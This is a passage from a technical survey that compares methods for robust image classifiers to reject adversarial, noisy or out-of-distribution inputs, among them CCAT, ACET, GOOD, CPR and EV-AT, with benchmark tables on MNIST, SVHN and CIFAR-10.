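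Experiments are therefore needed to determine how confident a network is on unusual images within the valid range. CCAT's low confidence on noise is one such experimental result, and it covers only valid images. If inputs have no fixed limits, as with some sensor readings, the theorem implies that a CCAT network would also be overconfident on some of them.

### Training on noise

Hein's group proposed training networks on noise as well as pictures. They made the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each batch consists of these images, and the loss pushes the network towards giving every class equal probability on them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) applies adversarial training to the noise images. It searches within an L∞ distance of 0.3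 of each one for the point with the highest confidence, then lowers the confidence there.

The table gives the share of inputs that networks trained on CIFAR-10 accepted with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures. Lower is better.

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
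| SVHN pictures | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 pictures | 100.0% | 100.0% | 59.0% |

Training on noise also taught the network to reject most house numbers, but it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's. Success on noise therefore does not reliably predict how a network will treat similar-looking photographs. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence on CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, but the networks still reached that confidence, so it did not remove the problem in the theorem either.

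### CCAT on optimised noise

Unlike ACET, CCAT lowers confidence near real images and never trains on noise. To test it on distal adversarial examples, Stutz and his co-authors started from uniform random images and searched for the highest confidence within an L∞ distance of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of these images that each network accepted at 99% TPR.

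| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| 50/50 adversarial training | 100.0% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| 100% adversarial training | 100.0% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| CCAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CCAT rejected every distal example, even on CIFAR-10, where its threshold is only 0.40. The task may be fairly easy, though, since the two detectors that use internal activations accepted only 0.0% to 8.6% of these examples on SVHN and CIFAR-10, despite failing on most attacked pictures. The attacker was also limited to much smaller changes on the colour datasets than in the tests by Hein's group, which allowed changes of 0.3 on every dataset.

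The search may also have been too weak. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, warn that a network can be flat around an OOD input because every unit in some layer outputs zero. The gradient is then zero, so an attack that follows it cannot make progress even if a confident point lies nearby. They needed several restarts and attacks transferred from other networks to avoid overestimating some defences.

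Random starting points also made attacks on CCAT near real pictures much weaker, and every distal example starts at a random point. The 2023 retest used a stronger search but did not include distal examples, so it did not check the 0.0% result.

### Corrupted pictures

CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. Counting only images accepted at the confidence threshold, Stutz and colleagues report a mean error of 8.5% for CCAT, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training and 16.2% for 50/50 adversarial training. CCAT rejected 27.9% of the corrupted images. Without the threshold, its mean error was 27.2%.

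The results for individual corruptions show where the rejections come from.

| Corruption | CCAT: rejected | CCAT: error on accepted | CCAT: error without threshold | Ordinary: rejected | Ordinary: error on accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 3.8% | 15.7% |
| Shot noise | 100.0% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 3.0% | 12.1% |
| Speckle noise | 100.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 3.0% | 12.4% |
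| Impulse noise | 99.9% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| Glass blur | 68.9% | 14.7% | 31.8% | 7.5% | 40.8% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7% | 9.3% | 12.1% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Motion blur | 3.5% | 11.9% | 13.6% | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| Pixelation | 3.0% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 9.7% |

CCAT rejects practically every picture with any of the four kinds of noise, and the published average counts its error on each kind as 0.0%. On the 14 corruptions other than noise and glass blur, the mean error is about 10.5% for CCAT and 10.0% for ordinary training. CCAT is therefore slightly less accurate where both networks accept nearly everything, and its lead in the published average comes from the five corruptions where it rejects most or all pictures.

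Counting rejected pictures changes the comparison a lot. The per-corruption figures imply that the ordinary network accepts and correctly classifies about 85% of all the corrupted pictures, and CCAT about 64%. CCAT is still right to reject the noisy pictures, because it would misclassify most of them. But the ordinary network classifies most of them correctly, so CCAT has lost an ability that the ordinary network has. A CCAT classifier could reject nearly all the grainy pictures that a camera takes in poor light.

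CCAT probably learns to predict equal probabilities for all classes when it sees faint noise spread over the whole picture, because its training perturbations resemble such noise. That would help explain why it rejects distal examples, which are nearly pure noise. There is much less reason to expect low confidence on a clean, sharp photograph of something unfamiliar.

On MNIST-C, the corresponding set of corrupted digits, CCAT's mean error on accepted images is 5.7%, compared with 32.8% for ordinary training. It rejects more than 60% of the images, including every image for six of the 15 corruptions. MSD, the network trained on several norms, has a similar error of 6.0% but rejects only 25.0% of the images. CCAT also makes confident mistakes on digits reduced to their outlines, accepting about a third of them and misclassifying 70.5% of those.

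### Photographs from other collections

Stutz and his co-authors did not test CCAT on natural images from other datasets, such as SVHN pictures shown to the CIFAR-10 network. Hein, one of the co-authors, co-wrote two studies in 2020 that tested out-of-distribution detection under attack, but neither includes CCAT in its comparisons.

The methods in those studies train on outside data. The simplest is outlier exposure, which also trains the network on a large collection of unrelated photographs, teaching it to give every class equal probability on them. It works well unless someone alters the outside pictures. The table shows Bitterwolf and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 networks tested on SVHN, which was not used in training. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well confidence ranks CIFAR-10 pictures above SVHN pictures. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.01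 to raise the network's confidence on the SVHN picture.

| Training | AUC, unaltered SVHN | AUC, attacked SVHN | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 97.6% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ACET, with outside photographs | 96.6% | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| GOOD, applied to all outside pictures | 75.5% | 58.9% | 56.9% |

Outlier exposure usually assigns attacked house numbers higher confidence than real CIFAR-10 pictures. ACET, which in this study used photographs instead of noise, resists the attack much better. A stronger attack might still lower its 88.0%, but the last column gives a lower limit that holds for any attack within the budget.

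To get a useful limit on the classifier's confidence, Bitterwolf's group developed GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which uses interval bound propagation. This method calculates lower and upper bounds on each number in the network when every pixel may change by up to ε. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the confidence for all permitted changes, and training lowers that limit on out-of-distribution images.

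On CIFAR-10, GOOD provides the guarantee but separates unaltered SVHN pictures worse than ordinary training does. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the outside collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contained pictures of CIFAR-10's classes after filtering. Training the network to have low confidence on those pictures also lowers its confidence on genuine CIFAR-10 pictures. A milder version applies the worst-case bound only to the 80% of outside pictures that are easiest to tell apart from CIFAR-10, and keeps an accuracy of 90.1%. The problem hardly arises for networks trained on SVHN. For these, GOOD guarantees an AUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with a budget of 0.03, and the network classifies 96.3% of clean house numbers correctly.

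*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced RATIO, which combines both types of adversarial training. The network learns to give the correct label on attacked familiar pictures and equal probabilities for all classes on attacked outside ones. The CIFAR-10 results below use an L2 budget of 0.5 for familiar pictures and 1 for outside ones, and the AUCs are averages over several outside datasets.

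| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

RATIO is as accurate as adversarial training on attacked pictures, without rejecting any, and more accurate on clean ones. ACET reached 52.3% robust accuracy without training on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Augustin and colleagues attribute both results to the extra training examples, which they say teach the network to ignore misleading details in any picture.

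Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two more published defences with better-adapted attacks. They also changed the network's architecture so that it provably avoids the growing confidence described by the ReLU theorem. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify detection within an L2 distance of an input. Their method works with any architecture and needs no further training, so it could in principle be applied to a CCAT network.

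*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating attacked in-distribution images as out-of-distribution. CCAT does something similar, because it uses the same confidence threshold to reject a slightly altered picture of a dog and a picture of something outside its known classes. The confidence alone doesn't show which kind of input was rejected.

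CCAT differs from these methods mainly in its training data. Bitterwolf's group used 50 million outside pictures alongside the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, while CCAT uses only the 50,000 and altered copies of them. CCAT therefore doesn't require anyone to choose an outside collection, and it avoids the harm done when such a collection contains familiar classes. But it is never trained on clean pictures of anything outside its classes, and results for adversarial training show that altered copies alone can make OOD detection worse. Adversarial training had an AUC of 88.9% on unaltered outside pictures, against 94.2% for ordinary training. CCAT's low-confidence targets might avoid that loss, which would be easy to check because Stutz and his co-authors have published their trained networks.

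## Other ways to train a classifier that can reject

In the 2023 retest by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold did at least as well as CCAT against attacks of the size used in training. The threshold requires no change to training and adds almost no computation at test time, because the network already computes its confidence. A more elaborate method therefore needs to outperform it to be worth using.

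The threshold itself adds little robustness. On CIFAR-10 at the training budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 47.6% of attacked pictures correctly when it had to answer every time. With the threshold, its robust accuracy with detection was 50.0%. A TRADES network went from 48.7% to 50.0%. But the threshold also made the adversarially trained network reject 13.0% of clean pictures. Judging from its accuracy before and after rejection, it would have been right on about 6 of those 13 percentage points and wrong on the other 7, so the threshold caught nearly half of its mistakes on clean pictures. This is useful if a person can take over the rejected cases.

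### Training the network to abstain

The earliest alternatives made rejection part of training. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) first tried a simple rule in which an adversarially trained classifier rejects every input within a certain distance of its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They then proposed Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), which learns the classifier and the region of inputs to reject together. In their tests, CARL was more accurate and more robust than the simple rule.

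*ATRO* (2020) trains a classifier and a rejection rule against worst-case perturbations, using the same penalties as Chow's rule. With two classes, the penalty for rejecting has to be below 1/2, because guessing at random has an expected penalty of 1/2.

Neither method did well in later tests. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* trained the same small network with each method on CIFAR-10 and attacked it separately towards each wrong class. With thresholds at 95% TPR, accuracy on the accepted images was 46.2% for CARL, 32.5% for ATRO and 34.2% for CCAT, compared with 53.7% for TRADES with a plain confidence threshold. The test puts ATRO at a disadvantage because its formulation covers only two classes.

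Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) added a "reject" output to the network's usual ten. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the training loss includes a term that takes the smaller of two losses for each attacked picture. One loss is low when the true class scores above every wrong class, and the other is low when "reject" does.

This design allows a guarantee. Sheikholeslami's group bounds the loss with interval bound propagation, which GOOD uses for out-of-distribution pictures. The method limits every score for all permitted changes at once. If the limits show that no wrong class can score highest for a given picture, no attack within the budget can produce an accepted mistake on it. CCAT offers no such guarantee. The bounds make high clean accuracy harder to reach, so the group gave the clean part of the loss extra weight, 2 on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues write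 that the extra class can improve certified robustness, especially at large budgets.

Chen's group tested only an uncertified version that used PGD in place of the interval bounds. That network rarely assigned inputs to its extra class, rejecting no clean images on MNIST or SVHN and 2.1% on CIFAR-10. Attacks designed to trigger rejections did not increase its loss. Its robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was 46.7%, about the same as adversarial training without rejection. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well the certified method works.

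All of these methods lose some ordinary performance when they gain robustness by abstaining. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that this happens whatever algorithm selects the inputs to reject.

### Rectified confidence

A confidence threshold fails when the network is confident in a wrong class. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics* starts from true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the correct class. On an adversarially trained network under attack, a threshold on true confidence gave 88.8% accuracy on accepted pictures, compared with 57.2% for a threshold on ordinary confidence. Nobody can compute true confidence at test time, because it requires the correct label, but a network can learn to estimate it.

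Suppose the classifier accepts only inputs with ordinary confidence above 1/2. If the answer is right, true confidence equals ordinary confidence, so it is also above 1/2. If the answer is wrong, the wrong class has more than half of the probability, which leaves the correct class with less than half, so true confidence is below 1/2. Among the accepted inputs, a true confidence of 1/2 therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

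One method estimates true confidence with a small second network that reads the classifier's internal features and outputs a number A between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is the ordinary confidence multiplied by A. Training pushes A towards the ratio of true to ordinary confidence, which is 1 for a right answer and less than 1 for a wrong one. The two networks share most of their layers, so the second adds little computation at test time.

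The guarantee survives if A is close enough to its ideal value. If the error in A is at most ξ/2, the classifier has to accept only inputs with ordinary confidence above 1/(2 − ξ). Rectified confidence is then above 1/2 for every right answer and below 1/2 for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.2, the limit is 0.56. Take an input with confidence 0.6:

- If the answer is right, the ideal A is 1, so the estimate is at least 0.9 and the rectified confidence is at least 0.54.
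- If the answer is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.4. The ideal A is then at most 0.67, the estimate is at most 0.77, and the rectified confidence is at most 0.46.

The weakness is the condition on A, because nobody can check the error in A without the correct label, and an attacker can look for inputs on which A is wrong. In the researchers' own tests, only about half of the attacked points met the conditions. Their method still did slightly better than a plain threshold in those tests, but not in the 2023 retest. There, its robust accuracy with detection was 48.8% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on SVHN, compared with 50.0% and 46.1% for a threshold on an adversarially trained network.

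The most direct extension of CCAT so far adds rectified confidence to it. This raised accuracy on accepted clean images from 92.4% to 94.1%, and accuracy under the attack that targets each wrong class from 34.2% to 36.5%. CCAT's mistakes were ranked better, but this evidently did not solve its main problem, which is that it makes too many.

### Rejecting when nearby pictures get a different answer

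Chen and colleagues' own defence is consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It implements the theorem that turns a classifier into a detector by rejecting inputs near the decision boundary, a rule Laidlaw and Feizi had also tried. CPR needs no training of its own and works with any robust classifier. For each input, CPR does the following:

1. Record the class that the network predicts.
2. Run PGD from the input, within a small set radius, to make that class less probable.
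3. Classify the final point. If the class has changed, reject the input, and otherwise return the recorded class.

The group set the radius as large as it could while rejecting about 1% of correctly classified clean pictures on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. This gave a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, with 20 PGD steps, and 0.0055 on the colour datasets, with 10 steps. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, and the predictions take two more forward passes, so CPR needs 22 passes per colour picture, compared with one for a plain threshold.

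The table gives the retest's CIFAR-10 results. The two columns on the right show robust accuracy with detection.

| Method | Clean pictures rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean pictures | Attacks up to 8/255 | Attacks up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0.0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, threshold | 13.0% | 90.6% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Extra "reject" class, uncertified | 2.1% | 88.1% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
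| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 89.4% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 93.2% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 9.6% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES with CPR | 9.6% | 86.3% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

CPR has the best robust accuracy at both budgets, and the size of its radius explains most of the pattern. To get a mistake past the check, an attacker needs a point whose whole neighbourhood has the wrong label. With a radius of 0.0055, a network therefore only has to withstand changes of up to 0.0259 to be safe at 8/255 (0.0314). This shortens the attacker's reach by about a sixth, which adds nine points of robust accuracy at 8/255 but is far too little at 16/255.

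On MNIST the radius is 0.1, so a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 should be safe at 0.4. Adversarial training with CPR reached 90.4% at 0.4, compared with 75.5% for CCAT and 0% for a plain threshold. However, the check is only approximate. TRADES without rejection had a robust accuracy of 89.3% at 0.3, and an exact check would have guaranteed at least that accuracy at 0.4. TRADES with CPR reached only 86.7%, so either the 20-step search misses some disagreements or the attacks at 0.3 missed some mistakes.

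CPR also rarely rejects a picture after a tiny change. On CIFAR-10, its total robust loss stays at 0.433 even if every rejection within 20% of the budget counts as an error, while CCAT's loss reaches 1.000 when only rejections within 5% of the budget count. If all rejections within the budget count as errors, the accuracy of adversarial training with CPR falls to 44.4% or lower, about three points below that of the same network without CPR.

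These results come from the group that designed the method, so the quality of its attacks matters. An attacker has to get past the ten-step search, which has no usable exact gradient. Chen's group ran the search in the forward pass but ignored it when computing gradients, reasoning that it moves the input very little. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.7% under AutoAttack, which ignores the check, 57.4% under the group's best attack, and 56.7% under all attacks combined. The combined figure is close to that of the best single attack, unlike CCAT's on SVHN in 2020, so these attacks mostly found the same mistakes. An independent test would still be useful.

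### Error-correcting codes

*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) replaces the single classifier with a group of networks. For a dataset with ten classes, it gives each class a 16-bit string, and any two strings differ in at least eight places. A separate network for each place is trained, without adversarial examples, to predict whether a picture's class has a 1 or a 0 there. At test time, the 16 predictions form a new string. If it is within a set number of bits of some class's string, the classifier returns that class. Otherwise, it rejects the picture. Classifying a picture takes 16 forward passes, or 32 for a dataset with 47 classes.

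The classifier can correct up to three bits, and the more it corrects, the more inputs it answers instead of rejecting. If it corrects three, an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted by fooling five networks, compared with at least eight if it corrects none.

The researchers compared the method directly with CCAT. The table gives results for attacked MNIST digits, as shares of all pictures.

| Classifier and L∞ budget | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
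|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT, 0.05 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 networks, three corrections, 0.05 | 95.7% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| CCAT, 0.1 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 networks, three corrections, 0.1 | 89.1% | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| CCAT, 0.3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 networks, no corrections, 0.3 | 0.0% | 58.9% | 41.1% |

The code-based classifier answers correctly on most slightly altered digits that CCAT rejects, but it fails badly at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05, it gives a wrong answer on at least a quarter of all pictures, compared with 1% or less for CCAT with a threshold of 0.3 or higher. But CCAT's perfect score on MNIST is misleading because the researchers used a standard PGD attack, which does not search for confident mistakes.

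The same experiments tested the MNIST classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. CCAT rejected at least 99.0% of these pictures at every threshold from 0.2 upwards. The code-based classifier rejected 96.1% with no corrections and 48.1% with three. This is some evidence that CCAT also rejects unfamiliar pictures that are not noise, although clothing is easy to tell apart from digits.

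### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved away from low-confidence targets. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) criticises CCAT for dealing mainly with overconfidence and neglecting underconfidence. The largest recent comparison, published by Sournac and colleagues in July 2026, covers six adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two architectures, four kinds of data augmentation and three training runs each. It omits CCAT, CPR and the abstain-class methods.

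Sournac's group rejects the least certain predictions first and scores each method by AUGRC, the area under a curve of accepted mistakes, where lower is better. AUGRC depends on how many mistakes the network makes as well as on how well it ranks them. If e is the error rate and AUC is the probability that a right answer is more certain than a wrong one, then

$$\text{AUGRC}=\frac{e^2}{2}+e(1-e)(1-\text{AUC})$$

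Solving this for AUC separates ranking from accuracy. The table gives the resulting AUC for five methods on CIFAR-10, with a large network and basic data augmentation. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) also perturbs the network's weights during training, IKL-AT penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, and EV-AT is the group's own method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | Implied AUC |
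|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 12.8% | 0.93 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.97 |

Higher robust accuracy does not reliably make a classifier better at ranking its correct answers above its mistakes by confidence. IKL-AT has the highest accuracy under attack but does this less well than plain adversarial training. With another kind of augmentation, a user who set the threshold to allow at most 5% errors among accepted answers under attack could accept 26% of pictures with TRADES and AWP, and 23% with IKL-AT.

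Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) is a response to this problem. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, adds 1 to each amount, and divides by the total to get probabilities. With ten classes and no evidence, every class has a probability of 0.1. With evidence of 90 for one class and none for the others, that class has a probability of 91/100, or 0.91. The classifier rejects inputs whose probabilities are too spread out (have high entropy), which takes only one forward pass. In training, the attacker looks for the input change that disturbs the evidence most, and the loss penalises that disturbance. CCAT pushes predictions on attacked pictures towards uniform, whereas EV-AT tries to keep them the same as on the clean pictures.

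The implied AUCs show that EV-AT ranks its mistakes about as well as plain adversarial training does. It also makes fewer mistakes, partly because it uses AWP. With a different augmentation and without AWP, its average accuracy over clean and attacked pictures falls from 71.5% to 68.5%, close to the 67.8% of plain adversarial training. The AUCs under attack are probably too high, because AutoAttack tries only to change the label, not to make the mistake confident. Consistent with this, plain adversarial training has a lower implied AUC on clean pictures, 0.87, than under attack.

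In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave an ordinary classifier unchanged and train a copy of it as a verifier. The verifier learns to recover the correct label on pictures altered to fool both networks. At test time, the system rejects a picture if the verifier gives too little probability to the class the classifier chose. This takes one pass through each network.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier is 93.0% accurate on clean pictures, and the system rejects about 5.6% of them. Among L∞ attacks that fooled the classifier, 57.2% got past the verifier. That implies a robust accuracy with detection of about 40%, since the ordinary classifier resists almost no attacks. When the verifier wasn't trained on attacks against itself, nearly all attacks got through, as they did with a plain confidence threshold on the ordinary classifier. The verifier was trained only on L∞ attacks, and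 95.6% of the L2 attacks with a budget of 3 that fooled the classifier got past it.

### Choosing by need

The figures below are for CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise, and network sizes differ between studies. CPR can use any robust classifier, so someone who has the compute for its 22 passes could try it on an EV-AT network.

| Need | Method to try first | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
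| High clean accuracy | Ordinary classifier with a separate verifier, or CCAT if one network must do everything | 93.0% before rejection for the verifier system; 93.2% on accepted pictures for CCAT | Robust accuracy with detection of about 40% and 27.7% at 8/255 |
| Attacks like those in training | TRADES with CPR | 57.1% at 8/255, and 62.0% on SVHN | 22 passes per picture, and no independent test |
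| Larger budgets | CPR | 90.4% on MNIST at 0.4 | Only 21.9% at 16/255 on colour pictures |
| Few rejections | EV-AT without a threshold | 88.2% clean and 55.4% under AutoAttack, answering every time | Every remaining mistake goes through |
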